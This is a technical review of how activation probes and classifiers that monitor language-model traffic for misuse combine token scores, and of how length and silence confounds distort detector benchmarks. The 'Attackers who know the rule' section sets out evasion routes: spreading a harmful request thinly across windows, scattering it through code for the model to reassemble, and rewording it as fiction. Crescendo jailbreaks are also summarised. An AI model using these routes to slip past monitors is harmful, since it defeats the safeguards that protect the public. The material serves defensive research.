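Eₜ = αsₜ + (1 − α)Eₜ₋₁, with E₀ = 0.

The input's score is the highest Eₜ. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly earlier tokens lose weight. When α is 0.5, the latest four tokens carry about 94% of the weight in Eₜ, so this rule is much closer to a maximum than to a mean.

The highest rolling-window mean averages every run of w consecutive tokens and takes the largest result:

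maxₜ (sₜ + sₜ₋₁ + … + sₜ₋(w−1)) / w.

Attention weighting is a mean in which the probe learns how much each token should count. Let yₜ be a list of features that the probe computes from token t's activations. Each part of the probe, called a head, has a learned vector q that sets the weights and a learned vector v that sets the scores:

Σₜ exp(q·yₜ)(v·yₜ) / Σₜ exp(q·yₜ).

The probe adds up the results from its heads. Softmax weighting is a simpler version that derives each token's weight from its own score. MultiMax drops the weights and adds up each head's highest token score:

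Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ).

With one head, MultiMax is the ordinary maximum.

### Dilution

Suppose a harmful passage of 20 consecutive tokens scores 5 per token and every other token scores 0. The mean score is 0.5 in a 200-token input and 0.005 in a 20,000-token input, so a threshold of 0.1 on the mean catches the passage only in the shorter input. Lowering the threshold to 0.004 would catch both, but a single token scoring 1 would then flag a harmless 200-token text.

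The table compares the rules on this example and on a harmless 20,000-token text in which one stray token scores 5. The harmful passage is not at the end of the input. Softmax weighting gives each token a weight of e raised to its score.

| Rule | Passage in 200 tokens | Passage in 20,000 tokens | One stray token in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.00025 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 | 0 |
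| Maximum | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| EMA, α = 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| Highest mean of 10 tokens | 5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Softmax weighting | 4.7 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Unlike the maximum, the 10-token window separates the stray token from the harmful passage, and its score for the passage does not depend on input length.

Softmax weighting delays dilution until inputs are longer, but does not prevent it. In this example, each harmful token counts about 148 times as much as a harmless one, which is enough when there are 180 harmless tokens but not when there are 19,980. To keep the score at half its full value, the ratio would have to be 999 at 20,000 tokens and about 50,000 at a million. Training on short prompts does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights, whether it derives them from the scores or learns them separately.

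### Many windows, many false alarms

Rules that score an input by its worst part avoid dilution, but like the maximum token score, they are more likely to raise a false alarm on longer inputs. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, 63% of harmless inputs with 1,000 independent windows are flagged. Keeping that share at 1% requires a rate of about 0.001% per window.

The stricter threshold can reduce recall a lot. Suppose window scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful windows score 4 points higher on average than harmless ones. The threshold then has to rise from 3.09 to 4.26, and the chance of catching a single harmful window falls from 82% to 40%.

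Rolling windows also overlap. An input of 10,000 tokens contains 1,000 separate windows of 10 tokens but 9,991 overlapping ones, each sharing nine tokens with the next. The overlapping set includes all the separate windows, so it produces at least as many false alarms, but it produces fewer than 9,991 independent windows would because neighboring windows tend to cross the threshold together. With independent, normally distributed token scores and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per window, the crossings come in clusters of about two. The overlapping windows therefore behave like somewhat fewer than 5,000 independent ones, and about 99% of harmless inputs of this length would set off an alarm. If the operator doesn't know how strongly the windows depend on each other, dividing the permitted total rate by the number of windows is always safe, though often too strict.

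Real false alarms cluster much more than independent ones would, because some harmless inputs look suspicious throughout and most never do. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on recorded sessions of AI agents, divided into chunks of one request, action or explanation each. The probe flagged 0.80% of the chunks in harmless sessions. Sessions in the whole test set averaged about 19 scored chunks, so independent false alarms would have affected roughly 14% of harmless sessions, compared with the 5.44% actually affected.

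Measuring the total false-positive rate is therefore better than calculating it from the rate per window. An operator can run the complete rule over whole harmless inputs of realistic length and set the threshold from the resulting scores. Alfano and colleagues set their threshold on whole sessions because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

Checking a conversation repeatedly as it grows raises the same problem. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that scores an answer as the model writes it and blocks everything after the first flag. A conversation passes only if it stays below the threshold at every check. If each check had a 0.1% false positive rate and the checks were independent, 50 checks would flag 4.9% of harmless conversations. The real figure should be lower, since each check covers mostly the same text as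 the one before.

Checking a score after every token instead of once at the end affects some rules more than others. A running maximum never falls, so both approaches flag the same conversations. A running mean can rise above the threshold and fall back, and it is least stable over the first few tokens. A mean that causes few false alarms when computed once per conversation may therefore cause many early ones when a monitor checks it continuously.

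### Google DeepMind's test on million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) measured both failures on real activations. The task was to detect requests for cyberattack help in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The training data contained short attacks, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and ordinary traffic. It also contained hard negatives, which are harmless cybersecurity requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. It contained no long prompts. Kramár and colleagues made the long test prompts by adding related code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests, until the prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start,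 at the end, or just before the last repository.

They chose each probe's threshold to minimize a weighted error,

Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i. The weight was 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false positives on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. The validation data for choosing thresholds contained only short prompts, so nothing in the procedure limited false alarms on long ones.

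The table gives the results for the main rules. The last column is the weighted error over all nine test sets, which also include short prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards).

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
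| EMA, α = 0.5 | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |

The mean probe missed only 13.69% of short attacks, so its failure on long ones is almost certainly due to dilution. A 100-token request makes up about one nine-thousandth of a 900,000-token prompt. The attention probe also missed most of the long attacks, as expected from the arithmetic of softmax weights. Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting triggers too often on long inputs, but in their results it flagged none of the long harmless prompts.

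The 20-head MultiMax probe failed in the opposite way. Each head's maximum tends to rise with input length, and summing the heads adds up these 20 increases, while random differences between heads partly cancel. A threshold chosen on short prompts then falls below the scores of most long ones. The 82.14% figure comes from a single trained probe, and another 20-head probe might do much better or worse. For each probe type, Kramár and colleagues trained from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. For some MultiMax versions, the test error varied enormously between starting points.

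The selected probe combines attention with windows. It computes an attention-weighted mean over every window of 10 consecutive tokens and uses the highest mean as the score. The window prevents a strong signal from being averaged over more than 10 tokens, and the averaging limits the effect of a stray token.

A probe's false positive rate also depends on whether it runs with the aggregation rule it was trained with. A probe trained and tested with MultiMax flagged 7.76% of the long harmless prompts. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with ordinary attention and switched to MultiMax only for testing, it flagged 43.97%. Ordinary attention averages over many tokens, so training with it does little to lower isolated high scores, which then determine the result under a maximum. A designer who changes the aggregation rule should at least reset the threshold, and should probably retrain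 the probe.

Training on long prompts fixed the attention probe without changing its rule for combining token scores, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. The activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the AI chips' memory, so the software constantly moved them in and out. The cost would matter more in a search over many designs than in a single final training run. Kramár and colleagues ran such a search with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its measured results. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced variants of MultiMax. The last variant, trained only on short prompts, missed 4.76% of the long attacks and flagged 1.72% of the long harmless prompts.

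These results are convincing evidence that the mean and ordinary attention fail, but they don't show which rule is best. When Kramár and colleagues resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the mean probe every time, but it beat the AlphaEvolve design only 51% of the time. The long prompts were also synthetic, and each attack was a single passage within a large amount of unrelated code, which favors rules that use a short window.

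Other kinds of data can favor the mean. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which an AI system's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. They compared six rules on activations from Llama 3.3 70B. Attention, softmax weighting and the mean did best, the maximum and the highest window mean usually did worse, and the last token was consistently poor. They attribute this to the fact that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The test texts were also short, averaging about 300 tokens (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*), so dilution was unlikely to show up.

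### Smoothing between the mean and the maximum

The exponential moving average (EMA) probe in the Gemini comparison originated at Anthropic. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues proposed it in 2025, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, because harmful content may be such a small fraction of a long prompt that noise obscures it when token scores are averaged. They trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The mean and EMA probes were trained identically and differed only in how they combined token scores during testing, so the comparison isolates the effect of the combining rule.

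The mean probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier the Anthropic researchers tested, which needed about 0.6% of the monitored model's computation. The EMA probe ranked between classifiers that needed 2% and 9%. A last-token probe did about as well as the EMA probe, unlike in McKenzie and colleagues' results, probably because the Anthropic researchers appended a question asking whether the prompt contained harmful biological information. The model's activations at the last token then reflected its answer to that question rather than the way the prompt happened to end.

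The EMA probe may have caused so many false alarms in Google's test because Kramár and colleagues averaged raw token scores, which have no upper limit. Their probe flagged 75.41% of the harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity and 13.55% of the long harmless prompts. In the Anthropic version, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues first converted each token score to a value between 0 and 1, so no single token could raise the average by more than 0.5.

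Anthropic's later probe averages over more tokens. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained it on means of 16 consecutive token scores, so if the other 15 scores are zero, a stray token has to score 16 times the threshold to cause a false alarm. In operation they use an exponential moving average (EMA) instead, because it stores one number rather than the last 16 scores.

They also changed the training objective, because their labels apply to whole conversations while the probe has to score every position. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the score of the opening toward 50%. They therefore weight the error at each position by exp(z/τ), divided by the sum of these values over all positions, where z is the smoothed score and τ is a constant. Low-scoring positions then add little to the loss, so the probe can give a harmless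 opening a low score even if the conversation later turns harmful. A high score anywhere in a harmless conversation still brings a large penalty.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on about 7,000 recorded attempts to get information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each method reduced the share of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. The researchers cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, about a fiftieth of the length of Google's long prompts. Their results therefore show that smoothing helps at moderate lengths, but not whether the false-alarm rate would hold at a million tokens.

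The full system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe, because a flag only sends the conversation to a larger classifier, whose score is then averaged with the probe's. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the larger classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. Google's selected probe flagged 1.23% of long harmless prompts, which would be a minor problem for a probe with this role but a serious one for a probe that blocks users directly.

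He and colleagues argue that softmax weighting and taking the maximum both let a few tokens determine the result, so technical terms in a harmless biology discussion can trigger an alarm. They train a probe on the average of the eight highest 16-token window means. For harmless conversations, they also add the variance of the window scores to the training loss, giving higher-scoring windows more weight. Extending this penalty to harmful conversations made detection worse, presumably because real evidence of harm can appear in separate places.

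At a false-positive rate of 1%, He and colleagues' probe had 35.55% higher recall, in relative terms, than strong existing probes on the biology tests. On the generic high-stakes data, it beat Anthropic's 16-token method by at most 1.1 points on the average-recall measure and trailed the best alternative by as much as 1.4 points.

Averaging the top eight windows protects less than it appears to against a single stray high token. The windows advance one token at a time, so that token belongs to 16 of them and can produce all of the top eight. If one token scores 5 and the rest score 0, the highest window mean is 0.31, and so is the average of the top eight. The variance penalty may therefore account for much of the improvement on technical vocabulary. Using eight non-overlapping windows would more directly require evidence from several parts of the text.

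The most recent comparison gives a weaker case for smoothing. Alfano and colleagues, at the company Reflection AI, replaced each token's score with the mean of the last K scores and tried K = 1, which is no smoothing, and K = 4. Their main probe, which carries a memory from token to token, did best on validation without smoothing. So did a probe without memory, while two of the other designs with memory did best with K = 4. The main probe can presumably use its memory to learn its own way of combining evidence, but that doesn't explain the results for these other probes. They did not test longer windows, such as Anthropic's 16 tokens.

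Their labels may matter more than the smoothing. They labeled each chunk instead of each session, so the training data showed where the harm was. In matched comparisons, probes trained on chunk labels were much better at finding the harmful chunks, while probes trained on session labels were slightly better at detecting that a session contained harm. The better choice for an operator depends on whether a flag stops a single action or refers the whole session for review.

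The main probe also rarely flagged long harmless sessions. It flagged 0.56% of 3,217 recorded coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, at a threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. An attention probe flagged 1.62%. The main probe again flagged fewer than the attention probe among sessions longer than 128,000 tokens, but there were only 339 of these, so the uncertainty is large.

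### Attackers who know the rule

None of these rules was designed to resist an attacker who knows which rule is in use. In Google's long attacks, the harmful request was always in one piece. Someone who knew that a monitor averaged over 10 tokens could try to spread the request so thinly that no 10-token window scored high. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a related attack on an earlier Anthropic system, in which the attacker splits a question into small functions scattered through a codebase and asks the model to reassemble it. These attacks often became detectable once the model began to answer, because the answer reassembled the question. The probes that Kramár and colleagues tested read only the input, so they would miss the reassembled question.

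Rewording attacks also remains effective. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite short attacks as parts of stories, and their selected probe missed 42.46% of them, compared with 8.58% of ordinary short attacks. They conclude that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defense. Alfano and colleagues replayed an automated attacker's successful attacks against their probe, and the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. However, the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, and at least one successful attack still went unflagged for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviors.

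The best evidence of resistance to adaptive attackers comes from Anthropic's system, which combines a probe with a classifier. In about 1,700 hours of attempts, paid testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. The test covered the whole system, so it did not measure how much the probe's way of combining token scores contributed to this resistance.

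## Testing whether a detector has learned length or silence

A detector can do well on a benchmark only because the items it should flag are longer than the rest or have less silence at the ends. The main checks for this are plotting the suspected variable for each class, training a detector on that variable alone, equalizing it between the classes, removing it from the training and test data separately, and computing partial correlations.

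The best-documented case comes from fake-speech detection. ASVspoof is a series of public challenges for systems that distinguish genuine from fake recordings, and its 2019 dataset became the most widely used benchmark. The part of the dataset called logical access contains fakes made by text-to-speech systems, which generate speech from writing, and by voice conversion systems, which alter a real recording so that it sounds like another person. Six such systems produced the fakes in the training and development sets. Thirteen produced those in the evaluation set, and eleven of these were new.

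### Plotting silence by class

Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, found that genuine recordings had much longer average silences at the start and end than the fakes from many systems. Developers usually trim silence from text-to-speech training data because silences of arbitrary length make training harder, so the systems' output has little silence at the ends. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, measured a median leading silence of 0.77 seconds for genuine evaluation recordings and 0.05 seconds for fake ones.

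Each system is worth plotting separately because the share of silence can differ between systems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the share of each recording that was silent in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*. It averaged about 0.4 for genuine speech and was clearly lower for most text-to-speech systems. The share for voice conversion systems matched that of genuine speech because these systems start from a real recording and keep its pauses.

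Fakes can also have more silence than genuine recordings. *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Chettri, Stoller and colleagues, 2019) studied the part of the 2019 dataset in which the fakes are replayed recordings. The same network had an equal error rate of 5.98% on the last four seconds of each recording but 10.77% on the first four, and the fakes turned out to have more silence at the end. On In-the-Wild, a collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, Elabid and Arar found a median leading silence of zero for genuine speech and 0.24 seconds for fakes.

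Plots like these show that a detector could exploit silence, but not that it does, and they help only if someone already suspects the variable being plotted.

### The length-only baseline

A length-only baseline measures how well a detector can perform using length alone. Müller and colleagues trained a small neural network on a single number per recording, the duration of its leading silence. Its equal error rate was 15.12% on the evaluation set, compared with 50% for guessing. The rate was 31.09% on the development set, where silence helps detect fewer of the systems.

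Zhang and colleagues used the share of silence directly as a score, with no training, and got an average error rate of 18.2% on the evaluation set. The score worked well only on text-to-speech systems, where the error rate was between 0.2% and 7.9% for each system. For each voice conversion system it was between 46% and 47%, which is close to guessing.

If a detector does no better than the baseline, there is no evidence that it learned anything besides silence. A detector that beats the baseline may still be using silence along with other cues. Müller and colleagues trained three larger networks on the full audio, which had error rates of 5.87% to 8.33%, well below the baseline. Adding the duration of silence as an input did not improve these networks, presumably because they could already measure it from the audio.

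The same check is useful for text. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested methods for detecting hallucinations, or false statements by language models, on three sets of questions. With a Llama model, the length of a single answer had an average AUROC of 0.671, compared with 0.678 for eRank, a published detector, and 0.784 for perplexity. Another language model judged which answers were correct, so a length bias in its judgments could have inflated some of these figures.

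*Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) includes a length control among eleven tests that a safety probe should pass. In a scenario that varied the persona in a conversation, the probes' AUROC was on average 0.204 higher across all models than that of a method that reads the model's responses. But response length alone had an AUROC of 0.995 on Llama and 0.64 to 0.71 on the other three model families, and only the Mistral probe beat it, by 2.5 points. In another scenario, the text around each request contained item numbers that correlated with the label, which a length-only baseline would not have revealed.

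### Equalizing length between the classes

If both classes have the same distribution of lengths, length alone cannot separate them. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes one way to do this for a probe meant to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. The benchmark prompts originally had a median length of 248 characters, and the ordinary user prompts had a median of 113. The researchers divided the range of lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of both kinds from each bin, which left 1,076 prompts per class. The two classes still differed in format, so the researchers had to test for that separately with rewritten prompts.

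Another option is to keep all the data and compute the AUROC within each range of lengths. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 for its detector across four equal-sized length groups. This is good evidence that the detector does more than measure length. The evidence is weakest for long outputs, because the top group ran from 174 to 854 characters, a range wide enough that length could still affect the AUROC within it. The longest tenth contained only 31 outputs, and the AUROC there was 0.865 ± 0.08.

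Researchers can also cut every conversation to the same number of turns. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) did this in *PSYCHOPASS*, where they tried to predict whether an attack on a language model would succeed. They generated 7,525 attacks with Crescendo, a method in which the attacker starts with innocuous questions and moves step by step toward a forbidden request. One language model attacked four target models, including a copy of itself. A judge model stopped each conversation as soon as the attack succeeded; otherwise, the conversation ended after eight turns.

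Ozmen and Majumdar converted each message into a list of numbers, treated the conversation as a path through the resulting space, and trained classifiers on the path's geometry to predict whether an attack had succeeded. The classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.991. However, every failed attack lasted exactly eight turns and successful ones averaged 3.3, so the number of turns nearly determined the outcome. The AUROC stayed at 0.991 when the classifiers weren't given the number of turns, because they relied instead on the total length of the path, which grows with every turn.

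A live monitor could never have reached that figure, because at the third turn every conversation still in progress has three turns, and nobody knows which will run to eight. The final length resulted from the outcome the classifier was supposed to predict.

When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only the first six turns of conversations with at least six turns, the AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the classifier and the method for converting messages to numbers. About 30% of the attacks the classifiers flagged had succeeded, compared with 21.9% of all attacks in the reduced set. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still about 0.61 for one classifier and 0.59 for the other, so a weak but real signal probably remained.

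Equalizing the turns also changed which attacks were in the test. The published percentages imply that the 2,926 remaining conversations included nearly all of the roughly 2,290 failures but only about 640 of the 5,240 successes, or 12%. The lower AUROC therefore applies to slow successes and is little evidence of how well the detector handles attacks that worked within three or four turns. Conversations with the same number of turns can also differ in word count. A refusal is often shorter than a compliant answer, so message length may have contributed to the remaining signal.

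Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounted for 95.1% of the original separation between the outcomes. If the scores in both classes are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUROC equals Φ(d/√2), where d is the distance between the class averages in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35 and one of 0.700 to d = 0.74. If length and the other features are also independent within each class, their squared distances add up, so length's share is 1 − 0.74²/3.35². These assumptions fit poorly when every failure has the same length, and the two AUROCs come from different sets of conversations, so the estimate is best read as showing only that length accounted for most of the separation.

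The guardrail Llama Guard 4 had an AUROC of 0.575 on the six-turn conversations and 0.488 on their first two turns. The comparison is not quite fair, since Llama Guard detects harmful content and was not designed to predict which attacks will work. All the conversations were attacks, so the experiment also does not show whether the geometric features could distinguish an attack from an ordinary conversation.

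### Trimming the training and test audio separately

Equalizing a variable shows how well a detector can do without it. To find out whether an existing detector relies on the variable, researchers can remove it from the test data and measure how the detector's performance changes. Müller and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of neural network, on the original recordings, and its equal error rate was 7.35%. When they trimmed the silence from the ends of the test recordings, the error rate rose to 35.32%.

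The rise may have occurred because the network used silence to recognize genuine speech, or because recordings that start and stop abruptly were unlike anything in its training data. The kind of error helps to decide between these explanations, because a network that relied on silence should start to classify trimmed genuine recordings as fake. Zhang and colleagues saw this with a different detector, which rejected more genuine speech after they removed the silence.

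A two-by-two design separates the causes better. The researcher trains one model on clean (untrimmed) audio and one on trimmed audio, then tests each on both. Let E(C,T) be the error rate of a model trained on clean audio and tested on trimmed audio, and so on. The cost of trimming only the test audio is

E(C,T) − E(C,C),

and the interaction is

[E(T,T) − E(T,C)] − [E(C,T) − E(C,C)].

A strongly negative interaction means that trimming the test audio hurts a model trained with silence much more than one trained without it. The table gives equal error rates for several detectors.

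| Detector and test set | Nothing trimmed | Test audio trimmed | Training audio trimmed | Both trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay detector, neural network | 5.98% | 19.8% | 11.20% | 12.85% |
| Replay detector, Gaussian mixture | 9.18% | 13.27% | 54.76% | 41.09% |
| SENet, ASVspoof 2019 | 1.14% | 25.5% | – | 20.1% |
| WavLM layer 4, ASVspoof 2019 | 1.48% | 7.75% | 5.37% | 5.99% |
| WavLM layer 4, In-the-Wild | 18.26% | 17.63% | 16.93% | 15.08% |

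The replay results from Chettri and colleagues show why one comparison isn't enough. The Gaussian mixture model, an older statistical method that scores short slices of sound and averages the results, lost only about 4 points when they trimmed silence from the test audio, but 32 when they trimmed the training audio too. It did worst when trained without silence and tested with it, which fits the explanation that silent slices were unlike its training data.

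Zhang and colleagues removed all silence from the recordings, including the pauses between words, and tested a neural network called SENet on the result. Retraining SENet without silence lowered its error rate on the evaluation set only from 25.5% to 20.1%. On the development set, which contains the same fake-speech systems as the training data, retraining lowered it from 14.8% to 3.26%. Müller and colleagues saw a similar gap when they trimmed silence only from the ends of recordings. One of their networks, trained on trimmed audio, had an error rate of 0.68% on the development set and 26.27% on the evaluation set. These networks depended on silence to detect fake speech from new systems, though they could recognize familiar systems without it.

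Newer detectors work much better without silence. WavLM is a speech model that learned from 960 hours of unlabeled audiobooks, and Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. At layer 4, trimming the test audio raised the error rate by 6.27 points for the model trained on clean audio, but by only 0.62 for the model trained on trimmed audio. The difference between these increases, the interaction, was −5.65 points, which is clear evidence of reliance on silence. But with both the training and test audio trimmed, the error rate was only 5.99%. The large failures of 2021 are therefore weak evidence of how well current detectors can work without silence.

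On the In-the-Wild dataset, trimming only the test audio hardly affected the model trained on clean audio, while trimming both the training and test audio lowered the error rate for most layers. The improvement of about 3 points at layer 4 could easily be due to chance, because the data include only 54 speakers per class.

The silence also affected conclusions about which WavLM layers represent the signs of fake speech. Researchers often study this by training a classifier on each layer and ranking the layers by error rate. On the evaluation set, trimming both the training and test audio reversed the order of 14 of the 66 pairs of layers. Layer 1 fell from sixth place to last as its error rate rose from 3.15% to 15.97%. Layer 5 remained the best under the main trimming rule, but layer 6 replaced it when Elabid and Arar trimmed more aggressively.

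Probes could predict the duration of leading silence about equally well from every layer, but trimming that silence hurt detection from some layers far more than others. A probe's success at predicting length or silence from a model's activations therefore doesn't show how much a detector uses that information.

### Problems with trimming

Trimming rarely removes all the silence. Elabid and Arar trimmed each recording to start at the first sound within 40 decibels of its loudest part and end at the last such sound. If a click came before a pause, the pause stayed. A classifier given only the leftover silence had an equal error rate of about 33% to 36%, clearly better than chance. With a limit of 15 decibels, trimming removed more than half of a typical genuine recording, probably including some quiet speech. A larger rise in errors with the 15-decibel limit could therefore come from losing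 either silence or speech.

Software often pads short recordings with zeros so that all inputs have the same length. WavLM's first layer rescales its values using an average over the whole input, including the zeros, so padding changes the features of the speech itself. In a random sample of files, padding changed the layer 4 features by 31% of their average size on clean audio and 44% on trimmed audio. An attention mask, which excludes the padding from attention in the later layers, reduced these changes to 15% and 34%.

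Trimmed files are shorter, so if an experiment pads its inputs, trimming also changes the amount of padding. Elabid and Arar avoided this by processing each file at its own length. The amount of padding was nearly useless as a cue, with equal error rates of 42% to 49%, and their detector performed about equally well with and without padding. They argue against padding because a recording's features should depend only on the recording.

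### Adding silence

Researchers can also add silence, which leaves all the speech in place. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) use added silence to distinguish shortcuts from domain shift. They define a shortcut as a property that correlates with the label in the training data because of how the dataset was made, and that the model has learned to use. Domain shift is a change in conditions, such as telephone compression, that makes the task harder for almost any model.

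Rubio and colleagues compared two detectors, one trained on audio with added noise and the other trained with a wider set of random changes, including trimmed silence. They added four seconds of digital silence to the start of each fake test recording. The first detector's error score, a weighted combination of its two error rates, rose to about 65 times its original value, while the second's rose by 49%. Telephone compression affected them about equally, with increases of 81% and 68% for one common standard. The first detector was evidently using silence as a shortcut.

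The relative figures make the second detector look better than it was. Its cost started at 0.203, compared with 0.004 for the first. After the added silence, its cost was about 0.30 and the first detector's was about 0.26, so it still did slightly worse. It did better only when both genuine and fake recordings received the extra silence, at about 0.18 against 0.26. The second detector's training also included echoes, background noise and simulated compression, so trimming may not fully explain its stability.

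More training data helped only partly. When Rubio and colleagues added the training set from the later ASVspoof 5 challenge, which had the same imbalance in silence, the first detector's cost still rose to about 17 times its original value.

### When silence is legitimate evidence

Silence can be a legitimate cue for detecting fake speech. Recorded silence contains background noise, breathing and traces of the microphone, which a speech generator may imitate badly. Müller and colleagues accept the audio content of silence as a cue and object only to its duration, which they think a dataset should balance between genuine and fake recordings.

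Zhang and colleagues used masking to separate the duration of silence from its sound. When they replaced the silent parts with zeros, which removed their sound but kept their duration and position, SENet's error rate rose from 1.14% to 3.44%. When they masked the speech instead and kept only the silence, the error rate was 6.24%. For the three voice conversion systems, the share of silence was nearly useless for detection, yet SENet had error rates of 6.2% to 19.8% from the silent parts alone. It must have relied on how the silence sounded, or perhaps on where it occurred. Trimming removes this evidence along with the duration cue, so a rise in errors after trimming overstates how much a detector depended on duration.

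Duration is probably not a useful cue for detecting fake speech in the real world. The reversed pattern on In-the-Wild suggests that such speech doesn't reliably lack silence, and anyone can add a second of silence to a recording. When Elabid and Arar trained a classifier on the silence measurements from ASVspoof and tested it on In-the-Wild, its equal error rates were between 49% and 58%, no better than guessing.

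### Partial correlations

When researchers can't change the inputs, they can at least adjust for a variable statistically. A partial correlation measures how strongly two variables move together after removing the part of each that a third variable predicts linearly. For a score s, length n and correctness c, the correlation of score and length after controlling for correctness is

(r_sn − r_sc r_nc) / √((1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_nc²)),

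where r_sn is the ordinary correlation between score and length, and so on.

Suppose a confidence score has a correlation of −0.25 with length and 0.40 with correctness, and length has a correlation of −0.30 with correctness. Controlling for correctness shrinks the correlation between score and length to −0.15, which describes how the score varies with length among equally correct answers. If length is a suspected confound, the 0.35 correlation between score and correctness that remains after controlling for length matters more, because it describes how well the score predicts correctness among answers of equal length.

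Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, report only the first kind. Their confidence score uses the model's probabilities for the first meaningful token of an answer:

1 − H / log K,

where H is the entropy of the K = 100 most likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. The score is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. On two sets of factual questions and three models, it predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.820. A method that compares ten additional answers for agreement in meaning had 0.793.

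The score's correlation with answer length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. After controlling for correctness, it was between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, one of the two question sets. On TriviaQA, it was still −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, but −0.05 for Qwen. The PopQA result is evidence that the score doesn't simply track length, since a score that did would still vary with length among correct answers. But these correlations would miss a nonlinear relationship, such as low confidence for both very short and very long answers.

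Gabriel and Wang's check also doesn't measure how much of the 0.820 would remain among answers of equal length. Most of it probably would, because the score is only weakly correlated with length. After controlling for correctness, the correlation is −0.18, so length accounts for only about 3% of the remaining variance. The calculation also doesn't use later tokens, so the remaining link with length probably comes from the questions themselves. Questions with longer answers may allow more ways to begin the answer.

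## Checking whether the evaluation favors length-dependent scores

An AUROC is only as reliable as the labels used to compute it. In tests of detectors for false statements by language models, a program often decides which answers are correct, because a benchmark may contain thousands of them, too many for people to check. If the program makes more mistakes on long answers, a detector that only measures length can get a high AUROC by predicting those mistakes.

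Suppose true correctness is unrelated to length, but the labeling rule marks every answer above 20 tokens wrong and every other answer right. A score equal to the answer's length then has an AUROC of 1 against the labels and 0.5 against true correctness. A detector that perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones gets 0.5 against the labels.

ROUGE-L, a common rule for grading answers, can mark a correct answer wrong because it is long. It finds the longest series of words that an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. If an answer of n words contains the whole reference of r words, its F1 score is 2r/(n + r), and researchers typically count answers as correct above a threshold such as 0.3 or 0.5. When the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and fails at either threshold. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty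 Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) examines question sets whose references mostly have only one or two words.

### Random label errors and shared biases

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out how labeling errors change an AUROC. Let A be the true AUROC, a the share of answers labeled correct that really are correct, and b the share labeled wrong that really are wrong. If, among answers with the same true label, the errors are independent of the detector's score, their result simplifies to

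measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1)(A − 0.5).

When a and b are both 0.9, true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.74 and 0.66. Every detector's AUROC moves toward 0.5 by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same apart from chance variation.

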